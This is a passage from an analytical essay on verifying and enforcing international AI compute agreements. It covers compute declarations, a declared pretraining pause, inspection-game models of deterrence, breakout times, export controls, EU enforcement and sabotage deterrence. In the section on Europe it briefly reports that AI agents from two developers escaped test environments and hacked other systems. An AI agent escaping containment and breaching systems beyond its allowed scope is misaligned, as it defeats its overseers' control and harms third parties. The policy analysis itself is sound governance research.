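But this is a weak test. If the true utilization could be from 20% to 60%, any declaration between about 1.5 million and 4.6 million chip-hours would have passed. DeepSeek could also have reported half the true token count and half the true chip-hours, and the calculated utilization would still have been 33%. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but outsiders have no comparable way to check the tokens or the hours.

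The choice of number format could even make DeepSeek's declaration look too high, although its critics suspect it of having more computing power than it admits. DeepSeek did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers, for which the chips' peak speed is twice as high as for 16-bit numbers. Measured against the 8-bit peak, utilization was only about 17%. An analyst who expected at least 20% would have concluded that DeepSeek had declared too many chip-hours.

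Satellites would have been little help. Epoch AI warns that it may miss sites of up to 100 megawatts, and by its formula, 2,048 chips of 700 watts each need only about 2.5 megawatts of IT power. If the declaration was accurate, one of the best-known training runs of 2024 could have fitted in a building that nobody would have noticed in satellite images.

The argument over DeepSeek's chips is mostly about how many it has in total. Tom's Hardware reports several investigations into whether the company obtained restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. DeepSeek's parent firm, High-Flyer, reportedly owned older A100s, and 10,000 of them at 33% utilization could have matched V3's declared compute in about 37 days.

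The V3 declaration could be true even if DeepSeek's total compute was large. DeepSeek could have trained the final model on 2,048 chips while using many others for experiments, and the final run's chip-hours don't show how large those experiments were. To estimate DeepSeek's total compute, outsiders would need to know how many chips it had and how busy they were over a year or more.

### A newer declaration

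According to LabIndex's *DeepSeek V4*, DeepSeek trained its 2026 model V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times V3's total and 3% below the EU's notification threshold. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, and a modest amount of it could have taken V4-Pro over the threshold, so outsiders can't tell from these figures whether the model crossed it.

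They also have trouble calculating V4's compute from its training hardware because they disagree about which chips DeepSeek used. Tom's Hardware says DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the model probably still relied on Nvidia processors, and Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 is here* says DeepSeek had not disclosed the training hardware. Without knowing the type of chip, they could learn little about V4's compute even from an exact number of chip-hours.

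The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China asks whether this is technically plausible. If it is, the claim would be important evidence about Chinese hardware, but a chip count alone isn't enough to calculate the training compute.

### Declaring that a run has not started

A developer can also declare restraint. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security around its parameters. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also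 moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to work such as alignment.

In the online discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader asked how anyone could tell the declared pause from an ordinary gap between training runs, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the time and compute on their later training. Another reader replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

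Anthropic says that it isn't pretraining the model before January and that it would otherwise have started in November. An auditor could check the first claim against a complete record of what the company's chips were doing, but would need earlier plans, such as dated schedules or chip reservations, to check the second.

Satellite images would be almost useless for checking either claim, because Anthropic still serves customers and continues its research during the delay. It also rents computing power from other companies, often under secret arrangements. The next model's release date won't verify either claim, because developers delay releases for many reasons.

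Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose records that would make such claims easier to check. A company would log each job's chip-hours, user, chip type and time. Every two weeks, it might publish how it had divided its compute between activities such as research and serving customers, and an outside auditor would verify the figures. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could withstand determined cheating, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

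A company with a million H100-equivalents could complete the example run in 30 days using 6% of them, or 60,000. A frontier model would probably need much more compute than the example run, so the audit could still expose a full-scale run during a six-week delay, though it could miss smaller ones.

Anthropic already has outsiders in its offices. In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The company has since started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That access might let METR confirm that no large pretraining job was running. Gyges doubts that METR is independent enough, because some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies and Anthropic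 can revoke its authority.

The delay would matter little even if it were confirmed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a model in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

### When is a refusal evidence of a violation?

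Even a developer that invites evaluators in may withhold information from the public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a plausible reason for an honest company to withhold it. A state would have the same reason, in stronger form, to refuse a rival's inspectors.

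How suspicious a refusal should look depends on how often compliant parties refuse. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a state is violating a limit, and that a violator would refuse inspection 90% of the time. After a refusal, Bayes' rule gives:

| Chance that a compliant state would refuse | Chance of a violation after a refusal |
|---|---|
| 5% | 82% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 60% | 27% |
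| 90% | 20% |

In the last row, the verifier learns nothing from the refusal. That row probably comes close to describing a superpower that has never let foreigners into its data centers, whatever it is doing inside them.

Economists have an argument, called unraveling, that a regulator can draw conclusions from a developer's silence. Suppose three developers have used 1, 5 and 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, all want to appear to have used as little as possible, and the regulator assumes that any silent developer used the average, 5 × 10²⁵. The smallest developer will prove its figure to avoid that assumption. The average of the other two is then 7 × 10²⁵, so the middle one will prove its figure too. Only the largest stays silent, and the regulator can infer that it did so because its figure is the highest.

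The argument holds only if compliant states can prove their compliance convincingly and without much harm to themselves. An AI developer may have to expose trade secrets to prove a compute figure, and a rival may still doubt the figure. A state that is behind may want to hide its weakness, and one that is ahead may fear that a detailed map of its data centers would help a rival sabotage them. Compliant states with any of these concerns could stay silent, as violators would.

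A refusal is stronger evidence of concealment if the state had already promised access, or if it refuses a narrow request just after inspectors find a contradiction. North Korea met both conditions in 1993, when it refused the special inspection at Yongbyon. The evidence is much weaker when a state that never joined an agreement turns down a general request.

A verifier can learn more from a refusal if its request is less intrusive. Many compliant states would refuse to let a rival tour their data centers, but fewer would object to a neutral auditor checking one building's total electricity use over 90 days and reporting only whether it was below an agreed figure. If a state refused that as well, the verifier would have better grounds for suspicion.

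## What use is detection if the verifier cannot stop the violation?

In 1960, the public debate on arms control was mostly about how to detect cheating. In *After Detection—What?* (1961), Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that detection was only half of the problem. He thought a government tempted to break an agreement would also consider how other countries would respond once they knew. The risk of detection would not deter a government that believed it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

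*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) recounts Iklé's doubts about most of the possible responses to a detected violation. People around the world would soon forget it. Sanctions would worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, and the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. That country could also take "restorative" military measures, which would put it back where it would have been without the agreement. But a cheater would then gain if undetected and lose nothing if caught, an attitude Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures would leave the cheater worse off than before, but the injured country would have to pay for a larger military and accept a more dangerous rivalry.

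Roberts also points out that when an agreement has many members, those the violation doesn't threaten have little reason to help. Middle Eastern governments showed limited interest in North Korea's nuclear program, as did East Asian governments in Iraq's. Some governments may also find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it.

Writers on AI verification often leave Iklé's question open. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is an overview of verification and enforcement for AI agreements, but its analysis stops at detection and does not specify what response would deter a violator.

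### When does the risk of detection deter?

In the early 1960s, Iklé's agency was among the first to commission mathematical studies of the problem, according to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004). An inspection game models an inspector with limited resources and a party that may want to break the rules. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal result as an inspection scheme that makes the inspected party choose to comply.

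A simple version needs only three numbers. Let V be what compliance is worth to the declaring party, G what cheating is worth if nobody detects it, and B what cheating is worth if the verifier does. If the probability of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p) × G + p × B on average. The party does better by complying if:

p > (G − V) ÷ (G − B)

With V = 5, G = 10 and B = 2, the threshold is 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5%. If inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting a violation, cheating is worth 6 on average and the party cheats. At 75%, cheating is worth 4 and the party complies.

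The threshold depends heavily on B:

| Value of detected cheating (B) | Detection probability needed to deter |
|---|---|
| −90 | 5% |
| 2 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 5 | 100% |
| 6 | No probability is enough |

When B is 6, a party caught cheating still does better than one that complies, so improving inspections cannot deter violations. Iklé's "tails we're even" corresponds to the row where B equals V, in which any chance of escaping detection makes cheating worthwhile.

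Avenhaus illustrates the top of the table with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. If the fine is 20 times the fare, they need to check only one passenger in 20 to make fare-dodging unprofitable. Heavy penalties therefore let an authority manage with few inspections. A verifier that cannot punish needs much better inspections, although it usually has less access.

False alarms make deterrence harder because they hurt parties that comply. If a false accusation lowers a compliant party's payoff by 2 and happens 10% of the time, the expected payoff from complying falls to 4.8, and the threshold in the main example rises from 62.5% to 65%. False alarms may also make the inspector reluctant to inspect. An inspector that expects compliance would rather skip an inspection than risk a false alarm, and a party that expects inspections to be skipped will sometimes cheat.

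Avenhaus shows that an inspector can solve this second problem by committing publicly and credibly to an inspection strategy. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) reaches a similar result for an inspector with a limited number of visits: if the inspector commits to the odds of an inspection in each period, the inspected party complies as long as some visits remain. A weak verifier could make this commitment as easily as a strong one, for example by writing random inspections into the agreement. The commitment still wouldn't deter a party for which B is above V.

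Nobody can measure these values for a real government. The formula is most useful for showing which changes would matter, and how a verifier that cannot prevent violations might still affect the cheater's decision.

### Resuming the race

A verifier that has limited its own AI development can respond to cheating by resuming it. The cheater then has to compete instead of enjoying a secret head start, which lowers B. If both countries preferred the agreement to an open race, the cheater also loses something when the race resumes, although Iklé would have called this response a restorative measure and expected little from it.

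*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this kind of model to a pause in AI development by two countries. The pause is worth 2.5 to each, a breakout that the rival doesn't answer is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. With these values, the formula gives a required chance of detection of (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. The verifier needs much less than certainty because the cheater has little to gain and a good deal to lose. Inspections at that threshold would be enough to deter a rational government, but a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success.

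The threat to resume also has to be credible. In Gan's example, the country that kept to the pause gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while its rival advances, so it restarts, even though this raises the assumed probability of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 40%. Gan also tries a more dangerous scenario, in which a full race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leading country would then rather fall behind than race, and its rival knows this. No amount of monitoring deters the rival until both countries have done about six months of safety research, which makes a race less dangerous.

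The more dangerous supporters of a pause think a race would be, the stronger their reason for wanting an agreement, but the harder it is to believe that either country would respond to a violation by racing.

Resuming also fails to deter cheating if the verifier discovers the violation after its rival has gained a decisive, lasting lead. Restarting may then only lower B from 10 to 9, still far above the 5 that compliance is worth. Gan finds that if two equally advanced countries pause and any lead is decisive, no finite amount of monitoring can deter either of them. If a cheater needs a 12-month lead, monitoring can support the pause for about a year, but if six months is enough, the pause can't begin, at least at the monitoring costs Gan assumes.

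In Gan's main example, a lagging country that secretly overtakes a paused leader would still lose the race to the final milestone after the leader restarts, because the leader has much more computing power. Overtaking the leader therefore helps the lagging country only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the country can use its AI against its rival before the rival catches up.

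The verifier may also be able to change V or G. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that agreements are more stable if the first party to defect gains only a small lead. Reducing G from 10 to 7 in the main example would lower the threshold from 62.5% to 40%. When B is 6 and compliance is worth 5, no inspections can deter cheating. If the verifier offered concessions that raised V to 7, inspections with a detection probability above 75% would deter it.

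### Detection has to come in time

A party's breakout time is how long it needs, once it decides to break the rules, to reach the forbidden result. For a response to prevent the cheater from benefiting, the timing has to satisfy:

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

Even certain detection can come too late to deter a violation. In one of Avenhaus's models, the violator's gain grows until the violation is detected. Suppose a violator gains 1 unit a month and loses 3 units when caught. Inspectors who are sure to detect the violation after a year will not deter it, because the violator will still be 9 units ahead. They would have to detect it within three months.

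Brundage explains that the 2015 Iran deal aimed for a breakout time of about a year, which would have given governments time to negotiate. For AI, Brundage thinks some very specific but important changes might take only hours, minutes or even seconds. An example might be switching off a safety feature that was slowing down automated AI research. Nobody knows yet whether the most dangerous activities would be that quick or would take months or more.

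For training compute, the verifier can at least calculate the breakout time. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, it is about 145 days for the running example's 20,000 chips and 29 days for 100,000. Suppose inspectors take up to 30 days to notice an undeclared run and 14 to confirm it, and their governments take another 60 to agree on a response. The total of 104 days is shorter than the smaller cluster's breakout time but far longer than the larger one's. Continuous monitoring might cut the first 30 days to almost nothing, but confirming the run and agreeing on a response would still take 74 days.

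Daley argues that an agreement "provides information, not a warning" if it exposes a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. Daley would therefore include monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenges and graduated consequences in the agreement. Agreeing on the consequences beforehand could save much of the 60 days, though a government might still hesitate to impose them.

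Negotiators could also set the limit according to the response time they need. *AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, suggests capping AI capabilities at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to build gravely dangerous systems. The wide margin allows for forecasting errors. If the true time were a third of the estimate, a three-year estimate would still leave institutions a year, which is enough time to react, but a one-year estimate would leave only four months.

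The post points out that AI breakout should accelerate. A country that has enriched half the uranium for a bomb can't use it to enrich the rest faster, whereas better AI helps researchers build the next system. A country that stops 80% of the way to a dangerous system might therefore need much less than a fifth of the total time to finish. The proposal is demanding because it involves destroying the parameters of some of the most capable existing models to gain enough time. It also relies on a forecast of future research that inspectors couldn't check by counting chips.

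### An agreement can run out of time

The time available may shrink even if everyone complies. In Gan's main example, the weaker country is six months behind when the pause begins. Both countries stop improving their AI, but the stock of chips keeps growing, and total compute doubles every six months. A secret program that starts later has more chips, so it takes less time to catch up with the paused leader.

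| Months since the pause began | Months a secret program needs to catch up | Detection rate needed to deter, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.5% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% |

The detection rate is roughly the chance that monitoring exposes an ongoing breakout in any one month. At the start, 3.2% a month is enough because it adds up to about 32% over the 12 months the cheater needs. After two years, the cheater needs less than half that time, so the verifier needs about twice the monthly rate to have the same overall chance of detection.

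Better monitoring costs more, and after about 19 months it costs each country more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that limit to almost 32 months. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the limit would be about 11 months. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these figures don't predict how long a real pause would last, but the response time shrinks regardless of those choices.

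This is a problem for Plan A, whose pause is meant to last five years. Growth in the number of legal chips keeps any hidden project comparatively small, but it would also shorten the breakout time of a government that decided to use its declared chips for forbidden training.

### When inspection exposes too much

Iklé asked what happens after detection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why governments so seldom accept inspections that would make detection reliable. Two rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why they rarely do, is incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access.

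In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. For an agreement to work, monitoring must be good enough to deter the first state from cheating (the transparency requirement). It must also not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information to attack, or to win an arms race, than keep the agreement (the security requirement). If transparency requires more access than security allows, no agreement is possible, even between states that would both benefit from one.

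Their model also gives a surprising answer to Iklé. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, even if the monitoring state could respond only slowly and ineffectively. With perfect monitoring, that state would know at once if the other started to arm. It would respond no more slowly than it would have without an agreement, so signing would not have weakened its military position. In the meantime, both states would have saved the cost of arming, and they could divide the savings so that each preferred to comply.

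The argument depends on immediate detection. If a country pauses its own AI development and discovers after eight months that its rival did not, it has lost eight months. A weak verifier could therefore benefit from an agreement with excellent monitoring but be worse off under one with poor monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman support the model with three historical settings that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to confirm that Germany remained weaker, while Britain resisted them because they might expose British weaknesses. The most successful agreements of the period limited large warships, which navies could count through ordinary espionage. Iraq later obstructed intrusive inspections even though it had no forbidden weapons left, because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned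 to overthrow its government.

Secrecy may not have been the only obstacle in these cases. Other historians of arms control give more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are hard to satisfy largely because adequate inspections would expose too much.

The severity of the problem depends on what else is near what inspectors need to see. Verifying a ban on producing plutonium requires access to a few large plants. Verifying a ban on turning existing plutonium into bombs might require access to many military bases, since a state can do that work quickly and in small buildings. Data centers are large, like the plants, but some of their secrets are more like those of the bases. One cluster may hold a company's most valuable model and also do work for an intelligence agency.

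### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that AI worsens the conflict between assurance and secrecy because the two sides will also use AI to analyze whatever they collect. A rival could combine a series of harmless-looking monthly reports of total chip use with power readings, job advertisements and shipping records. Together, these might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power. The rival can also store the reports and analyze them again with a better system years later.

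A host that expects this will judge each request by the most anyone might ever infer from the answer, and will hand over less. The verifier then becomes less certain, and politicians who oppose the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspections. Those demands increase the host's fear of spying. Better monitoring technology could therefore reduce the number of agreements both sides would accept.

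Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing each channel to reveal whether the host is complying and as little else as possible. The host could also check what the verifier had collected and kept. The designs that give a rival only fingerprints of a data center's traffic are attempts at this. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that filtering would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Filtering also can't limit what intelligence agencies learn in other ways.

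No compute agreement has gone through this cycle, so Daley's account is a prediction based on arms control. It could be wrong if filtering improves faster than inference. Daley proposes that the two countries' experts test systems together before negotiations harden, measuring what each system detects and how much it leaks. Joint testing might also make it harder for opponents to present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible.

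### What is a warning worth?

Daley's hypothetical US-Chinese agreement would give each country warning of the other's large training runs without limiting those runs. Such a warning is valuable only if the country that receives it can do something useful in response.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a rival will carry out a very large training run this year. If the run takes the other country by surprise, it loses 10. It can avoid this loss with an emergency program that costs 3. Without any warning, it has two choices:

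- Run the emergency program every year, at a cost of 3.
- Never run it, and lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average.

The country would choose the second. With a reliable warning, it could run the program only when necessary, at an average cost of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The warning is therefore worth 1.4, even though it wouldn't stop the rival. If the emergency program didn't work, or the warning arrived too late to start it, the warning would be worth nothing.

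A reciprocal agreement also requires the country to reveal its own runs. If it thinks it would lose more than 1.4 from that exposure, it should refuse. A leader that expects a lasting and decisive advantage would be in this position, since warning its rival would only help the rival respond.

Verification can also be useful when it shows that no violation is occurring. Chayes (2021), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, distinguishes deterring a would-be violator from reassuring the complying party. Reassurance requires no power over the other party. A government with good evidence that its rival is not training a giant model may feel able to spend more time testing its own.

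The verifying state may also ignore the evidence. Iklé's essay appeared just after a US election campaign in which a supposed Soviet lead in missiles was a central issue. Later in 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. The United States deployed more than a thousand anyway.

### Is verification worthless without enforcement?

Some critics of arms control use Iklé's question about what happens after detection to argue that detection is of little use. In this view, a verifier that can't stop a violation only learns of it sooner. It might even be worse off than without the agreement, if it held back its own program because it trusted the inspections. Several of the IAEA's cases support the criticism. Inspectors established that North Korea's and Syria's declarations were false, and the Security Council did little about it for years.

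But the claim treats stopping a violation as the only useful response. A country can also resume its own training, protect its networks, warn its allies or refuse the next agreement. The United States couldn't force the Soviet Union to take down the Krasnoyarsk radar, but it could withhold a treaty that Moscow wanted. Information can also prevent an unnecessary response, as when American intelligence found no large Russian violation of New START's limits after inspections ended. Verification is close to worthless only if nothing the verifier could do in the remaining time would improve its position. That could well be true of a decisive breakout that takes a few days, but the original claim is much broader.

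The opposite view, that finding the truth has nothing to do with enforcement, is also partly right. The age of a plutonium sample doesn't depend on who can punish whom. Power can even make findings less believable. Roberts describes how allies came to distrust American evidence about other countries' weapons after the United States made allegations it could not support convincingly. A neutral inspectorate with no army might persuade more governments than a superpower with better intelligence.

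But inspectors need the sample first, and enforcement often gets them access. After the 1991 Gulf War, the victors imposed inspections on Iraq. Roberts also cites Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator with North Korea in 1994, who credited sanctions with helping to bring its leaders to the decisions Washington wanted. Arms control treaties can also support enforcement. In Roberts's account, governments would not have had the will to impose such harsh terms on Iraq without the existing treaties.

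Even a modest penalty for refusing access can make it easier to tell whether a host has cheated. Suppose any host that opens a data center to inspectors loses secrets worth 1. In the main example, a host that has already cheated would get 10 if it kept inspectors out. If it let them in and they had a 62.5% chance of finding the violation, it would get 5 on average, minus 1 for the lost secrets, which leaves 4. Opening the site therefore lowers a compliant host's payoff by 1 and a cheater's by 6.

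| Penalty for refusing access | Compliant host | Host that has cheated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 3 | Opens the site | Refuses |
| 7 | Opens the site | Opens the site |

With no penalty, both hosts refuse inspection, so the verifier learns nothing from a refusal. With a penalty of 3, only the cheater refuses. The penalty is too small to make the cheater stop, but the refusal reveals the violation without an inspector entering the building.

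A verifier may be able to impose a small penalty by withholding its own declarations, as the United States did when it stopped sending Russia data under New START, or by closing its own sites to inspectors. This works only if the host values the data or access it would lose. It would also fail if a compliant host valued its secrets more than avoiding the penalty, which is likely when the host is a superpower and the inspectors come from its main rival.

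Stronger enforcement doesn't always produce more access. A compliant host will open its sites to avoid a penalty if it believes doing so will end the threat. Iraq's leaders believed the United States wanted to overthrow them whether or not they disarmed, so they had reason to fear both refusing the inspectors and letting them in.

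## Can chip controls, market access or threats of sabotage replace the power to prevent?

Even a modest penalty can make a refusal more informative, but to impose one, the verifier must be able to withhold something the other party values or threaten it with something it fears. Proposals for governing AI include four main ways to do this: withholding chips, closing a market, threatening sabotage, and placing each country's new data centers where its rival could reach them.

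### Withholding chips

The most detailed plan for using chips as leverage comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². They would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. At the speed assumed in the running example, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while the example's 20,000 chips would need about 35 hours. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, 16 H100s could reach it in about two years.

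Coalition members would also refuse, by default, to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to other countries. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting hidden violations would not prevent open ones, and they rely on export controls and enforcement for those.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a treaty to hold off on building superintelligence doesn't need every country to join, because an outsider couldn't get enough chips to build it alone. American companies design most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. An outsider's existing chips would gradually break down or become obsolete, and members would not let it rent theirs. Members could use the coalition's computers for approved purposes, while countries that stayed out would face trade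 restrictions. If an outsider seemed to be approaching superintelligence, the coalition could escalate from sanctions to cyber operations, and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware.

This argument is fairly convincing for countries with few chips. The coalition could limit their training without inspecting their buildings. But the limit would weaken as researchers found more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in four years. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research.

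The argument doesn't hold for a country that already has a large stock of chips, and the MIRI team says it is vital that such countries join. Once the United States and China had joined, the treaty would give them little power over each other. They would initially be the only members of its Executive Council, which has to approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The treaty's escalating penalties also apply to members, but to use them against either country, a coalition would need the power that a weak verifier lacks.

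### A rival that makes its own chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so it has some experience of denying chips to a rival without any agreement in place. Smuggling and decisions in Washington have both weakened the restrictions. Axios reported that President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, which were one generation behind its newest line at the time, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue.

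China also makes its own chips. Its output is probably only a few percent of American production, but could be enough to pass a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP within weeks. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns against planning around the strengths that put the United States ahead today without considering how China will use its own strengths. Denying China chips can keep its AI industry smaller than America's, which helps if the danger depends on who is ahead, but it can't keep China below a fixed compute threshold. The policy also becomes less effective as Chinese factories produce more.

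A supplier may gain more leverage by selling chips with conditions than by refusing to sell them. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes an American program that authorizes chip exports to preapproved data center operators who accept strict compliance measures. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes that the US government specify when restrictions apply, with tighter rules for chips that are easy to smuggle or misuse. If inspection were one of the conditions, an operator that refused it could lose its next shipment.

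Chip controls give the United States leverage over countries that depend on American chips, including the Gulf states. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* notes that the United States could withdraw export licenses if a Gulf government broke the terms. That would stop new deliveries, but recovering chips already delivered would be much harder. The government could try to seize those chips or turn to Chinese suppliers.

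Export conditions are harder to enforce in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that Chinese buyers can redirect chips after import or hide the real user behind shell companies, and that American auditors have little leverage there. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Washington may want to monitor exported chips throughout their working lives. Chinese buyers who see a license as surveillance have another reason to prefer Huawei's chips, even if those chips are worse.

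Export controls can also make a later agreement harder to verify. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo says that smuggling may leave the Chinese government unsure where the chips in its own country are. Even if Beijing and Washington both wanted a deal, Beijing couldn't prove that it had declared everything. Kokotajlo would like the controls either properly enforced or repealed. A full Chinese inventory might help Washington identify the smugglers, so Beijing could reasonably ask for an amnesty before handing over the inventory.

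### The price of selling in Europe

The European Union can restrict what a company sells in Europe, even though it can't stop the company from building a data center in Texas or Inner Mongolia. The AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission can fine developers for giving it false information or refusing it access to a model, as well as for breaking the underlying rules.

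These powers make a false declaration financially risky. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion, a fifth of it from sales in Europe. The largest possible fine is €600 million, while exclusion from the market would cost it €4 billion in sales every year. That developer has good reason to answer the Commission's questions, even if all its chips are in America.

The Commission can get documents and access to models more easily than access to the machines. Most AI data centers are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need another government's help to check a developer's figures against the hardware. It would have more to inspect if developers built more in Europe. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that developers have strong reasons to build wherever they can start soonest, and estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500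 million over its life. Germany had the longest timelines of the countries it ranked, so faster permits there might put more data centers within reach of European inspectors than a larger fine would.

The first major test of the new powers may come soon. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report from December 4. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, a developer might keep some of its riskiest work outside the Commission's reach by doing it before release. The investigations concern containment rather than declared compute,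 but heavy penalties for self-disclosed incidents could make other developers more reluctant to disclose anything, including their training compute.

The value of the European market to the developer also limits Europe's leverage. A company that expected a decisive lead in AI might give up €4 billion a year to keep its methods secret. A developer that lets anyone download its models, as DeepSeek did with V3, may have little European revenue to lose, and a secret government project has none. Market access therefore gives a weak verifier real power over companies that want to sell in its market, but almost none over a rival state.

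### Threatening sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival seems likely to develop superintelligence alone. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes their argument that a threatened government would then disable the rival's project through cyberattacks on its data centers or even military strikes. If every government expected this response, none would gain by trying to race ahead.

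Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) a country threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds. A country could therefore make that threat even if it was behind in AI and could never force its rival to accept inspectors.

Data centers are vulnerable to attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East on March 1, the day after the second war with Iran began. Although Iran is much weaker than the United States, it caused structural damage and cut off power. But those sites were within easy reach of Iran, and losing them did not stop American companies from training models elsewhere. Most countries couldn't threaten data centers inside the United States or China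 without risking retaliation far worse than anything they could inflict, so MAIM assumes a power to prevent that they don't have.

### Acting on uncertain evidence

A country able to carry out a threat of sabotage would still have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals can't observe each other's progress well enough. Chips and data centers are the easiest things to watch, but better algorithms can matter just as much. This is partly why DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025. A breakthrough might also happen faster than intelligence agencies could recognize it, and they would have to follow at least a dozen American laboratories, some spread over several sites. Spying could also raise tensions, since a country that discovers foreign agents in a laboratory can't easily tell whether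 they came to monitor its work or steal it.

The stakes could push a government to attack on weak evidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead. A warning system would detect 80% of such breakouts, but it also raises a false alarm in 10% of cases where there is no breakout. After an alarm, the chance that the breakout is real is:

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

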